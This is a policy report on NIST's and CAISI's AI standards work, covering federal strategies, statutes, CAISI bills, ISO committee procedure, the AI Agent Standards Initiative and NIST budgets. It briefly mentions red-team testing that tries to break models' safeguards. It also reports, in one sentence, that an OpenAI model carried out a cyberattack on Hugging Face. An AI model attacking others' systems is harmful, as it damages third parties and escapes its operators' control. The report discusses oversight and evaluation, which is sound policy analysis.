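- With the AI and cybersecurity industries, NIST and CAISI should make sure that standards for incident response teams cover failures of AI systems.
- NIST and CAISI should publish guidelines that help federal agencies run their own evaluations of AI, and NIST should help develop the science of measuring AI models.
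- NIST should remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF.

The first of these jobs is convening in the traditional sense, and it is more specific about AI than anything in the 2023 strategy. The last job shows one weakness of guidelines that NIST issues on its own authority. An administration can order changes to the AI RMF directly, but it would have to persuade a committee to change ISO/IEC 42001.

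The plan gives the government the lead in some areas. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST are to create technical standards for high-security AI data centres "in collaboration with industry". These centres would handle military and intelligence work, so the standards would probably count as government-unique under Circular A-119. The intelligence agencies are also to publish a standard on AI assurance, in consultation with CAISI and the Defense Department.

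The plan's section on diplomacy returns to the argument about China with a slightly more specific objection, that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. According to ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration wants to use America's position in standards bodies to argue for approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also objects to "burdensome regulations" in international AI proposals, so American delegates are expected to resist some kinds of rules as well as Chinese influence. None of these standards items has a deadline or a budget.

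### The 2026 security strategy

On 18 August 2026 the White House released a broader document, the *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026). It is the first White House document with that title since 1995 (Willrich, 2026, *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*). Only a few lines address standards. Under the strategy, the government will work with like-minded partners to shape the rules for important technologies in ways that help American competitiveness, and will ensure "robust and deliberate American participation on international standards bodies".

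That commitment closely resembles the second objective of the 2023 strategy but lacks the detail on how to achieve it. The new document's updated list of 14 critical technologies keeps AI, biotechnology, quantum technology and semiconductors, replaces clean energy with nuclear energy, and adds weapons technologies such as hypersonics. The comparison is imperfect because the 2023 list was specifically about standards and the new one covers national security in general. The White House plans more detailed strategies for individual technologies, so a fuller policy on AI standards may follow.

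### Would more money have made a difference?

Industry representatives expected the 2023 strategy to change little. Communications Daily's *Industry Welcomes Administration's New Standards Strategy, Doesn't Expect Major Change* reports on a webinar later that May, where Stephanie Travers of the telecommunications company Lumen said that private industry would go on leading standards work "like it has for the past 100 years". The speakers liked the strategy partly for that reason, since none of them wanted the government to take over. They also found it helpful to know the government's goals.

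They made modest, practical requests. Nick Fetchko of Verizon said a major standards meeting had to move from the United States to Europe, partly because of visa delays. Travers called the number of meetings held abroad "the biggest barrier" to wider participation, since companies with shrinking budgets approve domestic travel more easily.

Another view is that a strategy without funds cannot match state-backed competitors. Respondents to the government's consultation asked for "strong and sustained funding", and the White House called long-term investment "a prerequisite for strong and impactful technical contributions to standards". By that measure the follow-through was weak. The centre of excellence costs about $3 million a year on average and has to serve every critical technology, not only AI. If China pays for research, travel and committee staff as national policy, American officials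 can't make up the difference with newsletters and training courses.

This criticism is fair for quantum technology, where American companies are young, standards work has already begun, and public money could determine whether any Americans attend. It is weaker for AI, because the big developers can easily afford to send engineers to a committee. If they stay away, it is more likely because the technology changes too fast or because they see no commercial benefit, and a federal grant wouldn't change either.

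Money would help more with the people and tasks in AI that the market neglects. Universities, small companies and civil society groups struggle to pay for years of meetings. Developing reliable tests for dangerous capabilities also takes research that any competitor could use, so no single company has much reason to fund enough of it.

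## What Congress has told NIST to do about AI

Congress assigned NIST much of this measurement research in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, before the White House wrote its 2023 strategy. Both acts impose mandatory duties on NIST but give it no power over AI developers. They do not mention CAISI, which the executive branch created later and which several bills would now write into law.

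### The 2020 Act

The National AI Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. Its main provisions on NIST are now the section "Standards for artificial intelligence" in U.S. Congress' *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*.

Most of the verbs in that section make NIST a contributor to standards that other people write. NIST shall *advance* frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI. It shall *support the development of* technical standards and guidelines that promote trustworthy AI, and of others that test for bias. It shall also *participate* in developing AI standards, so that they reflect the state of the technology and come from transparent processes open to all stakeholders.

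The duty to participate is stricter than the one the 1995 Act places on all agencies, because it has no conditions about the public interest, mission or budget.

In its most specific order, Congress gave NIST's director two years, until 1 January 2023, to "work to develop, and periodically update" a voluntary risk management framework with other public and private organisations. NIST published the framework, the AI RMF, 25 days after that deadline. Because the order was only to "work to develop" a framework, even a much longer delay might not have violated it.

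Congress also required the framework to offer ways to build trustworthy AI systems, assess them and reduce their risks. The framework must define terms such as explainability, robustness and fairness, provide case studies, and incorporate voluntary consensus standards and industry best practices. NIST may not use it to require specific information or communications products or services.

These requirements limit how far an administration can rewrite the AI RMF. The AI Action Plan told NIST to remove certain references, such as those to misinformation. Congress did not require those references, so NIST can probably remove them. But the statute lists "fairness" and "bias" among the terms to define, and NIST has a separate duty to support standards for bias testing. It can't drop those subjects unless Congress changes the law. In March 2026, NIST still listed the revised framework as future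 work (NIST 2026).

NIST had one year to carry out two smaller duties. It had to develop guidance on voluntary data sharing between companies, research centres and agencies, and best practices for documenting the datasets that developers use to train AI.

Congress authorised $64 million for all of this work in fiscal 2021, rising each year to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025, or about $391 million in total. An authorisation sets a sum that Congress may later provide through a separate appropriations act. The 2020 Act authorised nothing after fiscal 2025, but the work continued. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, put NIST's AI appropriation for fiscal 2026 at $55 million.

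### The 2022 Act

The CHIPS and Science Act, known for its subsidies to chip factories, also has a title on NIST. In the text as amended by U.S. Congress (2023), the section on AI takes up less than a page. NIST "shall continue to support" the development of AI and carry out the activities of the 2020 Act, partly by expanding its scientific staff and research facilities and partly by supporting standards and guidelines for "safe and trustworthy" AI. The section also allows NIST to set up testbeds, including ones that examine what makes AI systems fail or leaves them open to attack.

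Congress requires more of NIST on biometric systems such as facial recognition. NIST must run a test program for them, measure their accuracy and bias regularly, and publish reports that a general audience can read. Vendors get "the opportunity to test" their products but do not have to submit them. Congress has not ordered a comparable program for general-purpose AI models.

Several other provisions cover all of NIST's fields but matter for AI:

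- NIST may hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. This power expires in August 2027.
- NIST may use "other transactions", a flexible type of agreement that avoids many of the rules for ordinary contracts and grants.
- NIST must lead the coordination of federal agencies' work on international standards.
- NIST must set up a five-year pilot program of grants that help small businesses, universities and non-profit groups take part in international standards bodies. The grants can pay for travel, training and membership fees.

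The pilot program would help the groups that struggle most with the cost of standards work, but the section creating it authorises no money specifically for it.

According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Congress authorised a total of $9.68 billion for NIST over five years, with the annual amount rising from $1.55 billion in fiscal 2023 to $2.28 billion in fiscal 2027. About $5.6 billion of this is for laboratory work, and most of the rest is for manufacturing programs. There is no separate amount for AI. Congress has since provided less than it authorised. For fiscal 2026, it provided $1.85 billion of the authorised $2.16 billion.

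### Mandatory and optional work

Both statutes use "shall" for duties and "may" for things NIST can choose to do.

| Task | Act | Duty or option |
|---|---|---|
| Advance frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI | 2020 | Duty |
| Support standards for trustworthy AI and for bias testing | 2020 | Duty |
| Work to develop a voluntary risk framework | 2020 | Duty, by January 2023 |
| Take part in developing AI standards | 2020 | Duty |
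| Advise on data sharing and dataset documentation | 2020 | Duty, by January 2022 |
| Support research on AI safety, audits and benchmarks | 2020 | Option |
| Produce datasets for AI research | 2020 | Option |
| Expand AI staff and research facilities | 2022 | Duty |
| Test biometric systems | 2022 | Duty |
| Set up AI testbeds | 2022 | Option |

The NIST work that matters most for frontier AI is largely optional. NIST has to maintain a risk framework and send people to standards committees, but it could probably stop testing frontier models without violating the 2020 or 2022 Act. The 2022 Act orders NIST to "carry out the activities" of the 2020 Act, which could be read as making the optional activities mandatory, but it seems more likely that Congress meant each activity to continue on its original terms.

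The duties bind only NIST. Neither statute allows NIST to demand a model, a document or a test result from an AI developer. Companies can ignore the risk framework and decline to share data. The nearest thing to compulsion in the NIST title of the 2022 Act is that the Secretary of Commerce prescribes standards for federal information systems, based on NIST's work.

### CAISI's legal basis

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The office stayed within NIST, MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. It took its third name in autumn 2026, after the government adopted the term "super intelligence", and now appears on NIST's website as the *Center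 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The 2026 renaming did not visibly change the office's job. The department has described the office, under both of its later names, as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. The office is also still publishing guidance. NIST has asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft about evaluating "SI-driven uplift", which means how much an AI system adds to what people can do without it.

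Congress has never passed a law establishing the office. FedScoop, a government technology publication, reported in 2026 that the office "lacks a formal authorization from Congress". That doesn't make its work unlawful, because the 2020 Act allows NIST to support research on AI safety, security and benchmarks and to sign research agreements with outside organisations, and NIST can use those powers through an office with any name.

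CAISI's partnerships depend on the other party's consent. In March 2026 NIST listed three memoranda of understanding with frontier AI developers, which give CAISI access to models before and after release. It also had research agreements with organisations such as METR, which evaluates AI models, and the think tank RAND.

Congress has acknowledged CAISI in one way, by setting aside money for it in appropriations. But a commerce secretary who can rename the office can probably also shrink or close it. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), which got the new name wrong, reported that the institute had narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, earlier that year.

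### Bills to put CAISI into law

Congress considered a bill for such a centre before the first renaming. House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) records that the committee approved the bill in September 2024, with endorsements from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended, would have set up a centre to keep the United States ahead in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The main 2026 bill has nearly the same official title, but without those words.

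That 2026 bill is H.R. 9363, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). Its sponsor is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and it has support from both parties. It would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST, which would be the office's fourth name. As drafted in June, the bill would give the centre's director these main tasks:

- Define a "covered frontier system" within 180 days of enactment. Most of the bill's provisions on testing depend on this definition.
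- Set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, under which the centre can run classified and unclassified tests. The tests would cover risks to national and economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
- Evaluate frontier systems from both the United States and foreign adversaries.
- Evaluate and improve defences against attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model or tricking it into ignoring its safeguards.
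- Help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards and guidelines, publish them, and assess whether developers adopt them.
- Compare American AI capabilities with those of foreign adversaries.

The director would have to consult AI developers before publishing any standards or guidelines. The bill does not require the director to consult independent researchers or the public at that point, although NIST often asks for public comments.

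The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June 2026 by 29 votes to 0. The committee's *Full Committee Markup* lists the amendments. Members added work on standards for AI agents and research on explaining how AI systems reach their outputs. They also told the centre to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research autonomously, which could become one of its more important jobs. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, withdrew an amendment on assessing AI risks to children.

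Other proposals had made less progress:

- The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft of nearly 270 pages, which Obernolte leads with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would authorise $300 million for CAISI over three years and allow higher pay for experts. It would also direct CAISI to work on the security of open-source software. Its most disputed part would override many state AI laws.
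- The American Leadership in AI Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced in the U.S. Congress in spring 2026, opens with a section on CAISI. It combines many earlier bills that grew out of a bipartisan House task force.
- A bipartisan Senate bill, S. 3952, has been before the U.S. Congress since February 2026. It deals with AI standards and evaluation, and would expand the power to hire technical experts. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

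In July 2026 members of the House introduced part of the Great American AI Act as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill proposes audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

None of the bills to establish CAISI appears to have become law by early December 2026. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists the committee vote in June as the last step for H.R. 9363. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

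On the same day, the committee approved other bills that would give NIST more AI work. NIST would write guidelines for preparing federal data for AI training, develop templates for documenting AI models, and support standards for detecting AI-generated content. It would also run a program for reporting flaws in AI systems, with a national database. The guidelines, templates and reporting program would be voluntary.

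### What a statute would change

The largest change under H.R. 9363 would be to make the work harder for an administration to end. The bill would make the evaluation of frontier systems mandatory instead of optional, and a commerce secretary could not abolish the centre without help from Congress. This protection would last only five years after enactment, when the June text ends the centre's legal basis. The secretary could also study whether to move the centre out of NIST or make it a separate agency within the department.

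The effect on funding is less certain. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice what CAISI received in 2026, but appropriators could still provide less. CAISI already receives money without an authorisation, so the figure would mainly be useful to its supporters in budget negotiations. If the law passed in 2026, the centre would expire early in fiscal 2032, before the authorised funding period ends.

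Obernolte considers his own bill's figure too low. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he proposed raising it to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. Committee chairman Brian Babin also supported an increase but did not want the dispute to endanger the bill.

The subject came up again at a hearing in July, the same week OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Obernolte cited the attack as evidence that CAISI's work was urgent. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" and said the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

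A statute could help with that problem, though the June bill would help only modestly. It would let the secretary hire up to 15 experts for the centre on the special terms NIST already has. NIST's existing 15 places have to serve every field it works in, and the authority for them expires in 2027, so a separate allowance would be a real gain for CAISI. Obernolte also proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too. Fifteen people is few for an office that would have to test frontier systems for several kinds of national security risk, although it could hire other staff on ordinary terms.

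The bill would protect information that companies give the centre for its work. The information would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the centre could not publish it without the company's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information to regulate the company's related activities.

This last protection would probably encourage developers to share more, since a regulator couldn't use the information against them, but it could also make enforcement harder. If a company gave the centre internal records showing that its safeguards fail against a certain attack, a state regulator could not act on those records, even if the state had a law on the subject, and would have to find the evidence some other way. The bill would also let the director decide whether to publish evaluations at all, whereas the 2022 Act makes public reports compulsory for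 its biometric program.

None of this would give CAISI power over developers. H.R. 9363 denies the director any "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". A developer could refuse to sign an agreement without penalty. CAISI could still test that developer's model once it was on sale, but would have no right to see it before release. CAISI has already evaluated Chinese models from DeepSeek. Without an agreement, it might also have to follow the developer's terms of service. Its current agreements waive the signatories' terms so that it can try to break their models' safeguards.

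## How NIST convenes: from a measurement problem to a published standard

NIST influences AI developers mostly through documents that others agree to use. An AI standard usually starts as measurement research, which NIST turns into a draft for public comment. Someone then proposes the draft to a standards body, whose committee writes several more drafts and votes on them. NIST runs the early steps, but its staff are a few of the many experts on the committee.

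### Finding something ready to standardise

A committee can't write a useful standard for a test until somebody knows how to do the test. NIST's own researchers work on such problems. In the agency's GenAI Challenge, for example, AI systems that generate content compete against systems that try to detect it, which lets researchers measure how well detection works.

Many AI topics stall at this point because the science is immature. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) warned that a standard that gets ahead of the science may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". The plan sorted topics by how urgent and how mature they were:

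- **Ready for standards:** terminology, documentation of models and data, security, incident response plans and some test methods.
- **More research needed first:** measuring the energy use of AI models, checking conformity with AI standards, and shared test datasets.
- **Basic research needed:** techniques for explaining how a model reached its output.

NIST put testing in the "ready" group, but said more study might be needed on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), on measuring effects on people in realistic settings, and on measuring whether safeguards work. Yet by March 2026, NIST staff in the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee SC 42 were contributing to a series of testing standards with two parts on red-teaming. Either the research advanced quickly or the committee started before the methods were settled.

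NIST also observes that AI standards tend to lag behind the technology. Wi-Fi equipment from different makers cannot connect without a shared specification, so the makers had a commercial reason to finish one. A chatbot works without a testing standard, so its developer loses little if the standard is delayed by another year.

### NIST drafts, workshops and federal coordination

When research is far enough along, NIST usually publishes a draft guideline and invites comments. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is at this stage, with a comment period of about three months. Anyone can comment for free, but NIST alone decides what to change, so an objector cannot block a guideline.

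This makes NIST fairly quick when it acts alone. It released a draft of its 2024 plan for AI standards that April, received 57 comments and published the final version in July.

Workshops are slower to produce results. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for better handling of AI incidents, and NIST held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says more than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere took part. NIST announced its report on 2 November, more than 15 months after the plan. The report lists remaining work, such as updating NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and settling how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility.

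NIST also tries to get federal agencies to agree. It chairs the Interagency Committee on Standards Policy, which has an AI Standards Coordination Working Group. According to NIST, the group promotes consistent federal policies on AI standards and helps coordinate government and private positions on international work. NIST periodically collects information on agencies' priorities in AI standards and recommends where they should engage. The group is useful mainly for spotting gaps and avoiding open disagreement between agencies.

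### Giving a committee a NIST text

People involved in AI standards have repeatedly told NIST that they need some standards as soon as possible and that a very wide range of experts should help write them. These demands conflict because resolving each additional participant's comments takes time.

In a pilot project called Zero Drafts, NIST picks a topic, publishes an outline, and then publishes a full draft, taking comments along the way. It then submits the text to a standards body through the usual channels. The committee starts with a fairly advanced document, and people who could never join the committee have already had a chance to influence it.

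NIST receives comments by email, through listening sessions that outside groups organise, and from both the interagency working group and NIST's AI consortium of outside organisations. NIST offered four topics and took up two of them, testing and the documentation of AI models and datasets. It did not take up technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, or terms for the parts of an AI system and the people who work on it.

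In March 2026 NIST staff were still turning the outlines into full text, so they had not yet shown that the pilot saves time. The pilot is also limited by design, because the committee can rewrite a zero draft as it likes and most of the people who commented on the draft will have no vote.

### Committee drafts and ballots

ISO and IEC give each country one vote, cast by its national standards body. NIST therefore has no vote of its own in SC 42. Its staff argue for their views in the US technical advisory group, and ANSI casts the US vote.

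| Stage | Who acts | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating countries vote on a new project | Two-thirds in favour, and at least five countries that promise experts |
| Working draft | A working group of experts writes the text | Agreement in the group |
| Committee draft | Countries send comments, sometimes in several rounds | Consensus in the committee |
| Draft international standard | All member countries may vote, over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating countries that vote in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
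| Final draft | Countries vote yes or no, over eight weeks | The same majorities, though a committee can skip this vote if the previous draft needed no technical changes |
| Publication and review | ISO and IEC publish the text, and the committee later reviews it | A review at least every five years |

A proposal can fail because too few countries offer people to do the work. Later, resolving comments takes the most time. Experts from dozens of countries may object to a definition, and the group has to answer each objection before it can issue another draft. The ballots take only a few months in total.

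NIST contributes expertise throughout. It lists 14 projects or series in SC 42 that its staff contribute to, on subjects including synthetic data, the reliability of AI systems and teamwork between people and machines. A NIST expert edits one of them, a common data format for reporting AI incidents. The editor of an ISO project drafts the text and incorporates the agreed changes, and so has more influence than an ordinary member.

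The agency sometimes wants to stop a project instead. In its March 2026 slides, it invited Americans to "help form coalitions to push back on ill-founded work". No country can block a standard by itself, so a US delegation that considers a proposal unscientific has to persuade others to vote against it.

ANSI (2025) noted in comments to the White House that an American chairs SC 42 and that ANSI serves as its committee manager. A chair is supposed to be neutral, so these procedural posts probably give the United States more influence over the agenda and pace than over the content.

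After publication, organisations need help applying the standard. NIST contributes to guidance on using ISO/IEC 42001 and to a project on conformity assessment for AI. It also publishes "crosswalks", tables that match parts of the AI RMF with parts of other standards and frameworks, so a company following one can see how much of another it already covers.

### How long ISO/IEC 42001 and other AI standards took

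ISO standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication, and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on AI management systems, seems to have been fairly typical. SC 42 was already drafting it in 2021. The roadmap NIST published with the AI RMF in January 2023 listed 42001 as a draft international standard, and ISO and IEC published the final version that December.

NIST released its main AI framework, the AI RMF, when the most prominent international standard on the same subject was already nearly final. NIST staff could still comment on the standard, and drafts of the AI RMF had been public for months, but a committee rarely restructures a text that late. NIST then made aligning the two documents a priority, which is partly why the crosswalks exist. To shape a standard, a NIST text has to arrive near the proposal stage, as the zero drafts are supposed to.

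Other AI standards have moved at a similar pace:

| Document | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terms | SC 42 began work in 2018 | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems | In drafting by 2021 | Published in December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems | A new proposal in January 2023 | Published in May 2025 |
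| Amendment to 22989, on generative AI | Under way by July 2024 | Still on NIST's project list in March 2026 |

The amendment is the most worrying case. It adds terms for generative AI to an existing vocabulary, which ought to be easier than writing a new standard. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a few months after the original vocabulary, and more than three years later NIST was still working on the amendment. In 2024 NIST put terminology in its most urgent group because many other standards, policies and regulations depend on it, so a delay there can slow work elsewhere.

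Revision can also lag. ISO does not have to review 42001 until 2028, although the committee may start sooner. The wait probably matters less for a management standard than for one that specifies particular tests.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's largest current convening effort is its work on AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending email, changing code or buying goods. NIST launched the project on 17 February 2026 with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. CAISI leads it, with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation as partners.

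NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) has three parts. First, NIST holds technical meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards, then writes voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards. Second, it works with developers to remove obstacles to open protocols, which let agents from different companies work together, while the National Science Foundation funds work on open-source software. The third part is research on agent security and on how an agent proves its identity. According to NIST, its security evaluations should also help consumers compare products.

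The initiative was partly a new label for existing NIST work, since two of its main activities had started before the launch. NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) on 8 January. On 5 February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents.

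These are the main results since then:

| Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| March | More than 80 substantive comments on agent security |
| 18 May | Summary of those comments |
| 27 August | Blog post on common identity problems with agents |
| 27 October | Blog post on principles for designing agent identity systems |
| By mid-November | Summary of comments on the identity paper, and an online resource hub |

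The count of security comments comes from the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, and the summary comes from *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). The identity paper attracted much more interest, and *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems with companies, plans a demonstration project on agent identity. *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* showed in mid-November that the centre was still collecting comments and had not drafted a project description. More than nine months after its launch, the initiative does not appear to have produced a finished guideline on agents, let alone a standard. NIST's November draft on attacks against AI systems, which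 includes a new index of attacks on agents, comes closest to a detailed technical text.

NIST's August blog post, *Back to the Future*, gives a better idea of what NIST learned. People often give an agent their own password, so the records cannot show whether the person or the agent acted. They also give agents access keys that last for months and open far more than the task requires. A common safeguard is to ask a person to approve each action, but people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

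Much of the remedy already exists. OAuth 2.0, an established private-sector standard, lets a program use part of an account without having the owner's password. NIST wants companies to use such standards now, while standards bodies work on the gaps. One gap is that a shop's website may be unable to distinguish a customer's agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that works on alternatives to passwords, is in the early stages of looking at ways to give agents their own credentials. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in the series.

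This advice is sensible, and it makes the slow pace less serious, because a company doesn't need a new standard to stop sharing passwords with its agents. But developers are not waiting for NIST to solve problems specific to agents. In 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to outside systems. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes a version dated 28 July 2026 that departed from earlier ones, particularly for services that run on many servers.

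The protocol's developers made a major revision while NIST was still reviewing comments. One of the protocol's features lets an agent ask its user for more information, and the protocol warns against using it to request sensitive data. NIST cites this private protocol's warning as an emerging good practice in an area where formal standards may not exist.

### Who takes part

Figures on who writes AI standards are hard to find. ISO lists the countries that belong to SC 42 but not the experts or their employers. NIST's announcement of the incident workshop gives total attendance without breaking it down by companies, universities and civil society. Companies probably supply most of the technical experts in AI committees, but these sources don't contain enough information to calculate the share.

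The cost of taking part is one reason to expect a corporate majority. Commenting on a NIST draft takes a few days at most, while following one ISO standard takes years. If an expert who costs $200,000 a year to employ spends a tenth of their time on one standard for three years and takes two $3,000 trips abroad each year, their organisation pays $78,000, before any membership fees. That covers one standard, and SC 42 has dozens of projects.

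NIST accepts that participation affects the quality of standards. AI standards often deal with how people and technical systems affect each other, so NIST wants committees to draw on civil society, academics, governments and enterprises of various sizes. It also warns that standards may not address the concerns of low- and middle-income countries unless those countries participate meaningfully.

Under the federal balance test, no single interest may dominate a committee, but whether a committee passes depends on how one counts interests. For American National Standards, ANSI normally looks for a committee in which no interest category has a majority, or more than a third of the members if the standard concerns safety. Typical categories are producers, users and general interest. An AI developer would count as a producer and a bank that buys its model as a user, so a committee could pass with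 very few members from outside business. ISO ballots don't count interest categories. Each country is supposed to balance its own interests before it votes, and an outsider cannot easily check whether it did.

AI committees can therefore be formally balanced even when people who are affected by AI systems, but neither make nor buy them, have little say. The zero drafts help somewhat by making it easier to give input early.

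Defenders of the current arrangement reply that companies know the most about how AI systems work and will have to apply the standards. This is a strong argument on technical questions, because few people outside the developers have run large models in service, and a test that ignores how engineers work would be useless. Most AI standards are also voluntary, and NIST argues that organisations will adopt the ones they find implementable and useful, so even a good standard could go unused if companies had no part in writing it.

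The argument is weaker for questions about how much risk to accept. ANSI wants private-sector-led standards to cover "acceptable risks, and tradeoffs" as well as data quality, security and testing. Engineers at an AI company may know better than anyone how often a safeguard fails, but that doesn't give them special authority to decide what failure rate is acceptable when other people bear the harm. ANSI does say that all affected parties, including government, should take part, and their participation matters much more for these questions than for a data format.

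### Judging standards by results

A well-balanced committee can still produce a standard that has no effect. Julia Lane, a NIST associate, wrote a report for the agency on how to assess the effects of standards. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, the report says that people often develop AI standards without a formal way to measure adoption, or to assess whether the standards encourage innovation or build trust. If so, the number of standards published is a poor measure of whether the system works.

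Lane proposes writing a "theory of change" in advance, which explains how an activity should lead to a result so that people can check each step. Developers would start with a goal and consider who would adopt the standard and why. After publication, they would measure what happened, ask users what was going wrong and revise the text. Lane told the publication that people who "just ask for standards" will get plenty of them, with no guarantee that anyone will adopt them.

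Lane's example is criminal justice, where city, state and federal agencies hold separate records on the same people. A standard for linking those records could require agencies to measure how often they make a wrong match. The agencies could then see whether errors fell after they adopted the standard.

For ISO/IEC 42001, the same method might begin with a count of the AI developers and users that hold a certificate. It would be harder to find out whether certified organisations have fewer serious failures than similar uncertified ones. Even a clear difference could be misleading, because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate. A better study would follow the same companies before and after certification, or compare companies whose customers required a certificate with companies whose customers did not.

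Lane's report sketches a possible approach and does not evaluate any standard. NIST asked for public feedback on it and planned an online event. The approach would be much easier to apply to new standards than to old ones, because before anyone adopts a new standard, a committee can decide what to measure and researchers can record how companies are doing.

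## Money, staff and buildings: what NIST can afford to do

NIST pays for most of its measurement research, guidelines and committee work out of its laboratory budget. In fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), that budget shrank slightly, even though the agency's total rose by about 60 percent, to $1,847.1 million. Almost all the increase went to outside projects chosen by members of Congress.

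### What the total includes

Earmarks in NIST's budget came to $663.2 million in 2026. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists $405.3 million for research and $257.9 million for construction. Congress specifies the project each earmark funds, so NIST can't spend the money on its own laboratories or roofs. AIP's *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026) leaves earmarks out of most of its figures.

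The table separates them from the rest of the budget. The request column comes from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, and the last column from the House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026).

| $ million | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
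| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Earmarks | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,156.9 | 1,847.1 | 853.9 | 1,299.8 |

Without earmarks, NIST had about $1,184 million in 2026, so the gap between what Congress authorised and what it provided is much wider than the one in the totals. Funding for laboratory research was also $46.6 million below the 2023 level reported in an earlier *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025), before adjusting for inflation.

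Congress protected the laboratories from a deeper cut in 2026. The administration had asked for only $707.2 million, and the Senate Appropriations Committee publicized its refusal to "slash" NIST's research and standards work.

### The AI share

Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement in 2026. Of this, "up to $10,000,000" was for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ, which quotes the instructions. NIST's budget tables list $56 million for AI, less than 7 percent of laboratory research funding.

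Published figures for CAISI's 2026 budget range from $10 million to $15 million. FedScoop reported $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years. NIST's 2027 request starts from a base of $11 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants CAISI to have more money, counts about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million Technology Modernization Fund loan that was spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. If nothing has replaced the loan, CAISI began fiscal 2027 with less money than the year before.

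### The 2027 request and what Congress did with it

The administration's request for fiscal 2027 would cut NIST's total budget by more than half. Most of the reduction comes from dropping earmarks, but the rest of the budget would still fall by 28 percent. The largest single cut would end federal funding for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a $175 million network of centres that advise small manufacturers.

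AI is the only laboratory program that would grow, to $73 million. CAISI's share would rise from $11 million to $27 million. NIST would spend $11 million of the increase on rapid testing of American and foreign models. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, with the aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

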